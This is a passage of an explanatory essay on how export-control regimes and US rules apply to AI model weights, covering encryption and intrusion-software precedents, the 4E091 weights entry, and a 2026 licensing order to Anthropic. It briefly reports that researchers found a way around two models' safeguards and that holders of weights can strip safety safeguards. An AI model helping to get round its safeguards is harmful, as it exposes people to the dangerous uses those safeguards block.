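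The missile regime's phrase "usable in" could also cover a good general model, which is suitable for many purposes, including parts of missile design. But it is hard to believe that any government would read the phrase that broadly. Spreadsheets and compilers are also suitable for parts of missile design, so the government would have to license most of the software industry.

Suppose an enrichment company fine-tunes an open-weight model on confidential rotor drawings, balancing procedures and fault reports so that its engineers can ask questions about them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List includes gas centrifuge plants and their specially designed equipment, and the technology directly associated with them is also controlled. The company clearly needs a licence to send the training documents abroad, but does it also need one to send the model?

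If the model gives the correct rotor dimensions when asked, the weights are in effect another recording of the same technical data. The definition covers information on media such as disks and read-only memories, and a drawing is still technical data after it is converted into a less readable format. If the model has learned only the company's vocabulary and report style, the case for control is much weaker. The exporter would have to test which is true. A test can show that the model reproduces controlled data, but it can't easily prove that no question would ever make the model reveal it.

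Identifying a portion is also not a problem with this model. The original weights are public, so anyone with the fine-tuned weights can subtract the original weights from them to find what fine-tuning changed. A licensing authority can concentrate on those changes, which are the company's contribution.

The origin of the data matters as much as the model's ability. If the company had used only published papers, it could argue that everything in the model was already in the public domain, even if the answers were almost as useful. A licence to export a centrifuge plant would not necessarily help the company. It also authorises only the minimum technology needed to run the plant, and nobody can be sure that a model will keep its answers within that minimum.

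Wassenaar and the MTCR do not list enrichment centrifuges, so their controls would be relevant only if the training data covered an item they do list. For example, Wassenaar's entries for composites might cover production data for a high-strength carbon-fibre rotor.

Engineers sometimes train a neural network to imitate a slow simulation. For a missile, they might run a trusted flight simulation a million times with different payloads, thrusts and launch angles, and train the network to predict the range and point of impact. The network then makes each prediction in milliseconds, and whoever holds it no longer needs the original program.

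The missile regime already treats simulation software as sensitive. Under one entry in the EU list, computers specially designed to simulate certain rockets need a licence only if the exporter supplies them together with software from two other entries, so the control depends on the software. A neural network that does the same job as that software would satisfy even the MTCR's strict meaning of "specially designed", because it has no other use. If the exporter sends the network with the few lines of code needed to run it, they could hardly deny that they are exporting software.

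They might deny it if they sent the weights alone. But the file would then be a model in the old engineering sense, a compact substitute for a table of trajectories, so it would probably count as technical data directly associated with a missile. A government could use the MTCR's own wording to control it under either heading.

The choice could matter more inside the EU, where Wassenaar's "required" test also applies to most missile technology. The engineers could argue that a faster simulation saves time but is not peculiarly responsible for a missile's range or payload. The test does not apply to software, so that argument would not help them if the network were classified as software. Software is therefore the safer classification for a government to use for a narrow network like this one, while the centrifuge model fits better under technology.

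Wassenaar's Munitions List might also apply if the missile is a listed weapon and the engineers built the network specially for it. The nuclear suppliers' lists don't cover missile flight. A general model that could write a similar simulation on request would probably need no licence under any of the three regimes, although it might be far more useful to a missile programme.

### The "neural computer" entry, and an entry for weights

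One existing entry mentions weights. Wassenaar's category for computers includes "neural computers", devices designed or modified to mimic the behaviour of one or more neurons. The EU's list follows the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*. Its definition distinguishes neural computers by their "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" between components, "based on previous data". The entry sets no threshold for size or speed.

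The entry on neural computers does not cover a trained model, because it applies to devices and a model's weights are a file. The device's own hardware must also be able to change the weights, whereas in ordinary AI training a program running on the chips calculates the changes. Once a model is finished, its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The entry would suit an experimental "neuromorphic" chip, whose circuits adjust their own connections as data passes through.

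The technology controls attached to the entry would also be hard to apply to weights. Someone might prepare weights for a neuromorphic chip, but those weights would not be responsible for the chip's ability to change its connections, which is the characteristic that Wassenaar controls.

EU governments used a new entry to control ordinary AI chips. It covers chips by how many multiply-and-add operations they can perform each second, adjusted for the length of the numbers. These operations apply weights to data, but the entry measures the hardware's speed, regardless of what the weights contain.

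Governments that want to control general models would probably have to give weights their own entry on the control lists. The format of the lists allows this, and the United States did it with 4E091. According to the National Law Review, the entry covered "parameters", defined as any value learned during training, so nobody had to work out which listed product the weights were required for.

Once an entry names weights directly, it matters less whether they are naturally software or technology, but the drafters still have to choose a part of the list. Under Wassenaar's present rules, the retail exemption would apply to an entry in part D, which covers software. A company that sold downloads of its most advanced model to any customer might then need no licence, provided that customers could install it without much help. An entry in part E, which covers technology, would avoid that. Alternatively,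 Wassenaar could switch off the retail exemption for weights, as it has for software controlled for its encryption capabilities.

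## What happened when software itself was controlled?

Encryption is the best-known case of governments controlling software for what it does, whatever machine it runs on. They later tried the same with tools for breaking into computers, and the United States tried it with software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. An entry for model weights would be much like these controls, because it too would have to describe a capability rather than refer to a listed machine.

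### Encryption and the length of a key

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government worried about its spread because foreign intelligence targets could use it to hide their communications. The State Department treated civilian encryption as a munition until the end of 1996, when President Clinton moved it to the Commerce Department's list. The Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) put the move into effect with *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996).

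In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on numerical thresholds for encryption. The agreement freed from control items with 56-bit keys, mass-market products with 64-bit keys, and products that manage keys of 512 bits, according to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2000). A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all. There are about 72 quadrillion 56-bit keys, and 256 times as many 64-bit keys. An attacker breaks the 512-bit kind of key by factoring a large number, so its length is not comparable with the other two.

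Key length is a convenient control parameter because it is easy to check, but computers were getting fast enough to break longer keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had used a purpose-built machine to find a 56-bit key in less than three days. The agreement freed encryption that a well-equipped opponent could already break and kept controls on the longer keys that businesses increasingly needed.

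Wassenaar's ordinary exemption for retail software would have freed much strong encryption from export controls, so the members replaced it for encryption products with a narrower Cryptography Note. The note keeps the usual conditions about retail sale and easy installation, and adds that users must not be able to easily change the product's cryptographic functions. In December 2000, the members dropped the 64-bit limit on products covered by the note.

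The condition that users can't easily change the encryption would be hard for AI models to meet. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and some technical skill can fine-tune them, while most people can't alter the encryption in their phones. If governments wrote a retail exemption for weights on the same terms, it would probably cover very few models.

The United States relaxed its encryption export rules in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export any encryption product to individuals, firms and other non-government users abroad, and to sell retail products to governments. Seven countries on the State Department's terrorism list remained excluded, according to FAS. Foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption in the United States. Later that year, another rule,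 published in the Federal Register, removed the distinction between government and private users for the EU and eight other countries.

The January rule also eased exports of open-source software. EPIC's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control* explains that programmers could export published source code without a government review, provided that nobody had to agree to pay a fee or royalty for products developed from it. They only had to send the government a copy or the web address by the time of export. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) ended this notification duty for most published encryption code, but kept it for code that uses non-standard cryptography.

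Notification is a much lighter requirement than a licence, because the government learns what people are publishing but does not decide whether they may publish it. A similar rule for open-weight models would be easy to comply with, but it would do nothing to stop a dangerous model from spreading. By 2000 the United States had largely given up trying to stop the spread of encryption.

### Controlling code for its "functional capacity"

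Before 2000, publishing software usually freed it from US export controls, but encryption software was an exception. The rules treated posting encryption code on the internet as an export unless the publisher took precautions to stop people abroad from obtaining it. The same code was not controlled when printed in a book, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999). The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that a reader could easily scan into a computer.

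The government justified this treatment by arguing that it controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any informational value. In January 2025, the US entry for encryption software, 5D002, still included a note to that effect. The National Security Agency had earlier recommended that officials control such software "solely on the basis of what it does", in a statement that the Ninth Circuit quoted.

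This reasoning is even easier to apply to model weights, because a reader can learn far less from them than from source code. It also avoids the objection that weights are not information. But it fits awkwardly with an entry in part E (technology) of the control list. If weights are controlled because they work like a machine, part D (software) seems a better place for them.

The note gives a reason why a government might control a file, but no test for which files are powerful enough to warrant control. For encryption, governments could use key length as the test.

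### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

Two American academics argued in court that the encryption rules violated the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the program, a set of instructions in English and the academic paper describing his method. It dropped its claim over the paper after he sued in 1995.

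In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one in Bernstein's favour. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The majority therefore considered the licensing rules a prior restraint, a requirement to obtain official permission before speaking, which American courts very rarely accept. The rules let officials refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials normally had 90 days to decide, but cases referred to the President had no time limit, and applicants could not challenge the final decision in court.

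The government argued that source code differs from blueprints and recipes because it can directly control a computer. The majority replied that expression does not lose constitutional protection because it has a useful function. In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson accepted that source code can convey ideas but considered this irrelevant in most cases. He argued that people generally export encryption code because they want to encrypt messages, so the rules regulated conduct rather than speech.

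The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code. It also did not have to decide how to treat a program whose publication posed a direct and immediate threat to national security, because the government had not argued that Bernstein's program did.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling in September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never happened, because the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the court sent the case back to the trial judge. She ruled in 2003 that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. McCullagh (2003) reported for CNET News that the dismissal followed a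 government assurance that it would no longer try to enforce parts of the rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his students. Officials decided that four of the five programs he submitted needed a licence. They let him export a printed chapter of his textbook, but said that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained listed software.

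The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It treated the code's function as relevant to how strong a reason the government has to regulate it, not to whether it is protected. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The judges accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but found that the record did not settle whether it did so here, and sent the case back for a decision on the new export rules.

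That decision never came either. Junger settled to avoid risking his victory, although he still considered the new rules constitutionally questionable, as he explained on LinuxSecurity's page *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*. A 2003 blog post with the same title argues that the government escaped defeat by loosening its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down.

Neither case settled whether the 2000 rules were constitutional or how the First Amendment applies to a file that only a machine can use. The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, treated computer code as speech in a 2001 copyright case. But it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Disputes over gun-design files have since raised similar questions.

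Model weights would probably receive weaker protection than source code, because even specialists can't read a large model's weights as they would a program. A challenger could still argue that researchers publish weights to let others examine a model and reproduce its results. Bernstein won partly because he gave the court extensive expert evidence of how cryptographers use source code, and AI researchers could try to gather similar evidence about weights.

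A speech claim would be strongest for someone who wants to publish a model, and weaker for a company that moves its secret weights to its own data centre in another country, because the company is hardly communicating with anyone. People write and read training code, unlike weights, so the reasoning in both court cases applies to it fairly directly. A government that wanted to license the publication of weights would be wise to set firm deadlines and allow appeals to a court, which the encryption rules failed to do.

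### Intrusion software and the security researchers

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added controls on "intrusion software" after reports that companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists. The controls were aimed at those companies, some of which later faced prosecution.

Wassenaar defines intrusion software as software that gets past a computer's defences to reach its data or make it follow outside instructions. The definition excludes several common tools, including debuggers, which programmers use to find faults.

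The Wassenaar list covers the systems and software that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, such as the control panel from which a police officer manages spyware on a suspect's phone. It does not cover intrusion software itself. If it did, the owner of an infected laptop might need a licence to take the laptop abroad. A separate entry covers the technology for developing intrusion software.

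The technology entry caused most of the trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually has to prove that it is serious, often by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A typical exploit gets past the program's protections and makes it run outside instructions, which is almost exactly how the controls define intrusion software. If the researcher then explained the exploit to the program's manufacturer in another country, the explanation could count as technology for developing such software.

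Security researchers pointed out that this is ordinary defensive work. It often involves people in several countries, and it is urgent, because criminals may find the same flaw while the researcher waits for a licence. Under American law, even a conversation between colleagues of different nationalities in the same office might have needed a licence.

The United States proposed its version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of denial for products that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. Many companies and researchers objected. The Commerce Department abandoned the proposal, and in 2016 the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the entries.

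In December 2017, the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and the exchange of information needed to respond to a cyber incident from the technology controls. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The members also narrowed the software entries from software that operates intrusion software to software that commands or controls it, and exempted software that only provides authorised updates.

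The United States adopted the controls in a rule of October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar members first agreed on the entries. The rule added a licence exception that allows most cybersecurity exports to most countries, with tighter conditions for government customers in countries of concern. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product to break into a system without its owner's permission.

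The control of intrusion software is a closer parallel to model weights than the control of encryption is. Encryption controls could use key length as a clear threshold, but intrusion software has no comparable number, and attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. A control list entry that described models by a dangerous skill, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, would also cover the models that defenders most want to use.

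The 2017 exemption for vulnerability reports would be hard to copy for weights. It works because a report has a limited purpose and an identifiable recipient, the company that can fix the flaw. Someone who receives a model's weights to test their own network can later use them to attack someone else's. An exemption for defensive use would therefore depend on how far the government trusts the recipient. It would make more sense for a hosted model, because the developer can monitor what customers do.

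### The temporary control on satellite-image software

In January 2020 the United States put one type of AI software on its control list without waiting for any of the regimes to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) took effect on the day it appeared, and the Bureau invited comments afterwards. The rule required a licence to export the software to any destination except Canada.

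The entry, 0D521, covers software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used to recognise images, to analyse geospatial imagery. The software has to do all of the following:

- let the user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface, to collect examples of what the network should and should not look for;
- adjust the examples of the object for differences in scale, colour and rotation;
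- train the network on the examples;
- use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

The four conditions make the entry very narrow. It would not cover a program that met the other three conditions but took typed commands instead of using a graphical interface, nor would it cover general software for training neural networks. The Bureau did not explain why it chose these conditions. They left most of the AI industry unaffected, but they may also have made the control easy to avoid by changing a program's design.

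The entry does not list the trained network. A company could therefore train a network to find missile launchers, keep the training software at home and send only the weights abroad. 0D521 would not require a licence, because the weights do not provide a graphical interface or train anything. The corresponding heading for technology, 0E521, was empty. The 2025 American control on weights, 4E091, instead listed the product of training.

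The Bureau used a procedure called the 0Y521 series, which it created in 2012 for items that seem to deserve control but do not fit an existing entry. The Y is a placeholder for the letter of the relevant part of the list, so software is classified as 0D521. The Commerce Department can add an item, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, if the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or if foreign policy justifies control. The Bureau reviewed applications to export the satellite-image software case by case. The only licence exception covered certain exports by or for the US government.

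A 0Y521 listing lasts one year. The Bureau can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the United States has proposed the control to the relevant regime. After that, the Bureau can extend it only if the Under Secretary for Industry and Security finds that doing so is in the national interest. If the Bureau neither extends the listing nor moves the item to a permanent entry, the item becomes EAR99, the American label for goods, software and technology that are subject to export law but not on the control list. Most exports of EAR99 items need no licence.

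The United States submitted its proposal to Wassenaar during the first year, but the pandemic delayed discussion of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that Wassenaar did not formally convene in 2020 and had too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021. The Bureau extended the control a second time, until 6 January 2023.

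The control appears to have lapsed on that date. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, which the site last checked for updates in June 2026, shows no amendment after January 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security still prints the entry in its own table, but this doesn't mean the control is in force. The table also includes an epoxy designed to hide components from X-ray imaging, whose temporary listing was due to end in November 2016.

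There is no sign that Wassenaar accepted the proposal or that another government adopted the control on its own. If Wassenaar had accepted it, the United States would presumably have given the software a permanent entry. The pandemic explains the delay up to 2022, but not why the control disappeared afterwards.

The 0Y521 procedure would suit model weights in some respects. A government could list a worrying kind of model within weeks, and because the listing expires, it would have to reconsider the control as the technology changed. But one country's control does little if developers elsewhere can supply a similar model, and a much narrower AI entry failed to get through Wassenaar in three years.

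## How has the United States applied export controls to AI models?

The US Commerce Department has tried to control AI models in two ways. In January 2025 it added the weights of the most advanced models to its control list, under the entry 4E091, which covered copies of the weights but not use of the models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models that the company offers over the internet.

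### The 2025 entry for weights

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before it left office. Most of the rule dealt with exports of advanced AI chips, but a small part of it, entry 4E091, covered the weights of any AI model "trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'". An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Developers had to count every operation used in training, including any later fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and prepare the data.

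The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the count with a single layer of a neural network that has N weights. To process one item of training data, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results, which takes about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. For D items of data, the total is therefore

operations = 6 × N × D

By this formula, training a language model with a trillion weights on about 17 trillion fragments of text would take about 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau called the number of operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and allowed for replacing it if someone found a better measure.

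The entry did not cover published model weights, or new versions of a published model that took relatively little extra training to make. It also excluded closed-weight models that were less capable than the best published one, because anyone who might steal such a model could download a better one instead.

The Bureau required a licence to export the covered weights to any country, but made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied places, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. If these companies put certain security measures in place, they could receive weights without a licence even at a site in another country, unless the site was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau would review applications to send weights outside the allied group under a presumption of denial. An American developer could therefore have stored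 its weights in its own data centre in India, but the Bureau would probably have refused it a licence to give a copy to an Indian company.

The Bureau exempted employees of companies based in the United States or an allied country from the deemed-export rule, so those companies' foreign engineers could work with the weights in California without a licence.

The rule also applied to models that American companies had no part in making. If a developer trained a model abroad on chips or servers covered by certain entries on the US list, the weights became subject to American export law. For example, a French company that trained a sufficiently large model in France on such chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Brazilian customer. The Bureau reasoned that nobody could train a model of that size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips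 made with American technology.

If a cloud company rented computers to the American subsidiary of, say, an Indian company to train a model above the threshold, it had a duty to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. Otherwise it risked helping the customer break the law.

The Bureau stated that it was imposing no new limits on access to models through apps or programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send questions to a hosted model. It wanted people around the world to keep using advanced American models while the weights stayed in secure places.

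### Why the Bureau chose weights

The Bureau gave mostly practical reasons for controlling weights. A country without thousands of advanced chips can't easily produce its own weights, and someone who holds a model's weights can more easily remove its safeguards against dangerous requests. A single leak could also be permanent. In the Bureau's example, a terrorist organisation that obtains the weights once can use all of the model's capabilities indefinitely.

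These reasons support a licence requirement more clearly than a presumption of denial. The Bureau said the presumption would make officials examine every application closely, but they could do that while judging each case on its merits. A better argument for the presumption is that nobody can reverse a mistaken approval, so it may be worth refusing some harmless exports to avoid one disastrous one.

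The Bureau did not control less advanced models because companies had already stored them around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. It expected models trained with 10²⁶ operations, which it called the next generation, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* reports that the Bureau did not believe any existing model met the entry's terms.

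The Bureau controlled this type of model before anyone had built one. This meant there were no copies already abroad, but the Bureau had to choose the threshold without knowing what the models would be able to do.

### A control that nobody enforced

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

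The Commerce Department said that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* describes only objections about chips. Chipmakers such as Nvidia argued that limits on sales would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers, and the European Commission complained that the rule gave dozens of countries second-tier status. The control on weights seems to have been withdrawn mainly because it was in the same document. Its withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that licensing weights was unworkable, but nobody ever had to comply with the control, so there is also no practical experience to show that it would have worked.

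In May 2025 the Commerce Department only announced that it planned to rescind the rule, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. Accounts that date the rescission to that month, including the Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic order, are therefore slightly misleading. Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although no company had reason to expect a penalty for ignoring it.

The Bureau did issue guidance on AI models at the same time, warning companies that supplying chips or computing services to train a model for a Chinese company could be a sign of a prohibited use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Military intelligence was also one of the grounds for the order to Anthropic a year later.

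### The order to Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 the White House released an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for AI companies to work with the government when releasing their most advanced models. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a binding "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company privately that a named export now needs a licence. The text was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

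The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models or releasing them to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. A foreign national here means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there. The letter therefore covered some of Anthropic's employees in California. According to public reporting summarised by Mayer Brown, it followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards.

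Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not restrict.

The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on dual-use exports. It allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 CFR 744.22, allows the Bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

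The second ground is hard to reconcile with a worldwide order. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gave officials some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence. However, the firm knows of no earlier case in which the Bureau used this provision to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The government could argue that a Chinese agency might open an account through a front company in Norway. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

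On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting Anthropic's foreign employees, and certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter gave no exemption for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models to a small group of partners first. It received no public order to do so, which suggests that the letter to Anthropic may have influenced other companies.

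The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Accounts differ on what restrictions, if any, remained on Mythos 5.

The table compares the order with the entry for weights, which was still in the regulations at the time.

| | Entry 4E091, January 2025 | Order to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Weights of any closed-weight model above the threshold, with some exclusions | Two named models |
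| Foreign customers of a hosted model | No new limit | Licence required |
| Foreign employees of American companies | Exempt | Licence required |
| Companies based in allied countries | Exempt if they met security conditions | Licence required |
| Public comment | Invited | None |

To cut off foreign customers, who never receive the weights, the Commerce Department had to treat the use of a model as an export.

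### Is using a hosted model an export?

The letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and the "release of the model" to a foreign national. It is unclear whether answering a customer's question counts as either, since only the answer leaves the company's servers.

In three earlier advisory opinions on cloud services, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau said that remote access to software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. It reasoned that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Mayer Brown notes that companies rely widely on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the Bureau's website at the end of June 2026.

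The opinions do not fit AI models perfectly. An engineer who rents computing power from a company has to supply the expertise, while a customer of an advanced model may get some of it from the model. This difference is a good reason to reconsider the rule on remote access, but it does not show that the existing rule already covers an AI model's customers.

In 2016 the Bureau issued a rule explaining that a release of technology has to reveal the technology to someone. "Merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily count, and neither does theoretical or potential access. A customer of Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code, so the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer from the model as a release of the model.

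According to the essay, the government would probably reply that a customer can extract much of a model's ability through distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The government could argue that if access lets someone copy what matters about a model, providing that access is close enough to handing over the model.

In response, the essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It argues that the possibility of distillation, likewise, should not count as releasing a model. This argument is strong for foreign users inside the United States but weaker for users abroad, because sending listed object code to another country is an ordinary export. The better argument for users abroad is that Anthropic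 doesn't send them any code.

Distillation also requires far more questions than most customers ask. The risk of distillation might justify limiting bulk use or requiring licences for rival AI laboratories, but it hardly justifies requiring them for ordinary users abroad, such as a paralegal in Toronto with one question.

Under another theory, which the Harvard Law Review credits to Rozenshtein, a model's individual answers might be technology if they contain information necessary to develop an item on the control list. The user clearly receives the answer, so nobody has to show that the model itself was released. For example, an answer that gave a foreign user unpublished production data for a listed composite could plausibly be an export.

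But most answers contain nothing of the kind, and the Commerce Department did not base its order on them. It required a licence for the models as a whole, before they had produced the answers in question. The government would therefore have to show that access to possible future answers counts as a release, which is hard to reconcile with what the Bureau said in 2016 about potential access.

The government might also cite sanctions law. The Treasury Department already restricts some cloud-based services to Russia, which is a precedent for blocking a service delivered over the internet. Those restrictions rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the President power over a wider range of transactions. But the act also bars controls on "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify.

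Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would expressly let the Bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that the Bureau lacks this power now, and WilmerHale adds that the Bureau had argued for the bill. That weakens the government's position, but perhaps only slightly, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have.

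The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the models might be exempt because American export law does not cover widely disseminated software. This argument in Anthropic's favour seems less persuasive. Many people could use Fable 5, but they could not download it, copy it or pass it on, so it would be odd to treat its closed weights as published.

Under the existing rules, the case against treating ordinary use of a model as an export is considerably stronger than the case for it. The order had a firmer basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights.

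### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation technology company and Anthropic customer, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June, The Star reported in *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion has employees in Canada. In its complaint, Legion describes Fable 5 as integral to building and running its platform and says its contract gave it a right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

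Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against its enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argues that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allow. It also raises the argument about informational materials, which could matter if the government tried to reissue the order under sanctions law.

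The court does not appear to have ruled in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. The Commerce Department lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and the government could now argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that the Department might send another letter. If the case ends without settling the question, as the encryption cases did, AI companies will still not know whether the government can require a licence for foreign customers.

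### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, along with the rule that extended American law to weights trained abroad, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the Bureau as stating that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

It made the change in a new rule on remote access to AI chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. The rule requires a licence to export the chips to a foreign data centre that will give companies based in China and other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the limit.

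The rule may affect who can train or run a model, though it does not control weights. Holland & Knight reports that it can apply even if the data centre's direct customer is not Chinese, as long as that customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. For example, if a company in Singapore rents a large number of chips in Malaysia to run a model for a customer in Shanghai, the chip supplier may need a licence.

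The Bureau was more careful about the legal basis this time. It attached the control to chips, which are exported physical goods, and treats a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer that needs permission. It therefore does not have to claim that a customer who rents computing power has received an export. WilmerHale still doubts that the Bureau has the authority to impose every part of the rule, because the rule in effect regulates a service.

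This approach also leaves a large gap, because the rule covers only chips in foreign data centres. It does not apply when a Chinese company rents computing power inside the United States, or when a company in California uses chips in the United States to answer questions from customers in Shanghai.

The Bureau did not replace 4E091 with another entry for weights. An American developer can now send the weights of its most advanced model to most countries without a licence, unless a catch-all control applies or the Commerce Department sends it an is-informed letter. In June 2026, Mayer Brown suggested that a more predictable option would be for officials to publish a temporary control under the 0Y521 procedure once they know which technical features concern them, so that every developer would know the limit.

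## What do the nuclear suppliers' technology rules offer?

The American controls on AI models dealt mainly with who could receive them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules also set conditions on what recipients do with the technology. Suppliers that sell uranium enrichment plants are expected to withhold the knowledge needed to build more. Both ideas could be useful for model weights.

### Conditions that follow the technology

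Under Part 1 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, the *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), governments should control the technology for a listed item as strictly as the item itself. A supplier that sends drawings of an enrichment plant to a state without nuclear weapons should therefore attach much the same conditions as it would to the plant itself. The table shows the four main conditions and how a government might adapt them to a copy of a model's weights.

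| Nuclear condition | Possible equivalent for weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's government promises not to use the transfer for a nuclear explosive | A promise not to use the model for weapons or cyberattacks | A general model has many uses, and most leave no trace outside the computer |
| The recipient accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material | Inspection of the data centres that run the model | Inspectors have no material to count |
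| The recipient protects its nuclear material and facilities against theft | Security standards for the servers | One breach can release the whole model |
| The recipient passes items on only with the same assurances, and in sensitive cases only with the supplier's consent | A ban on sharing the weights without permission | The sender of a copy keeps the original, so nothing goes missing |

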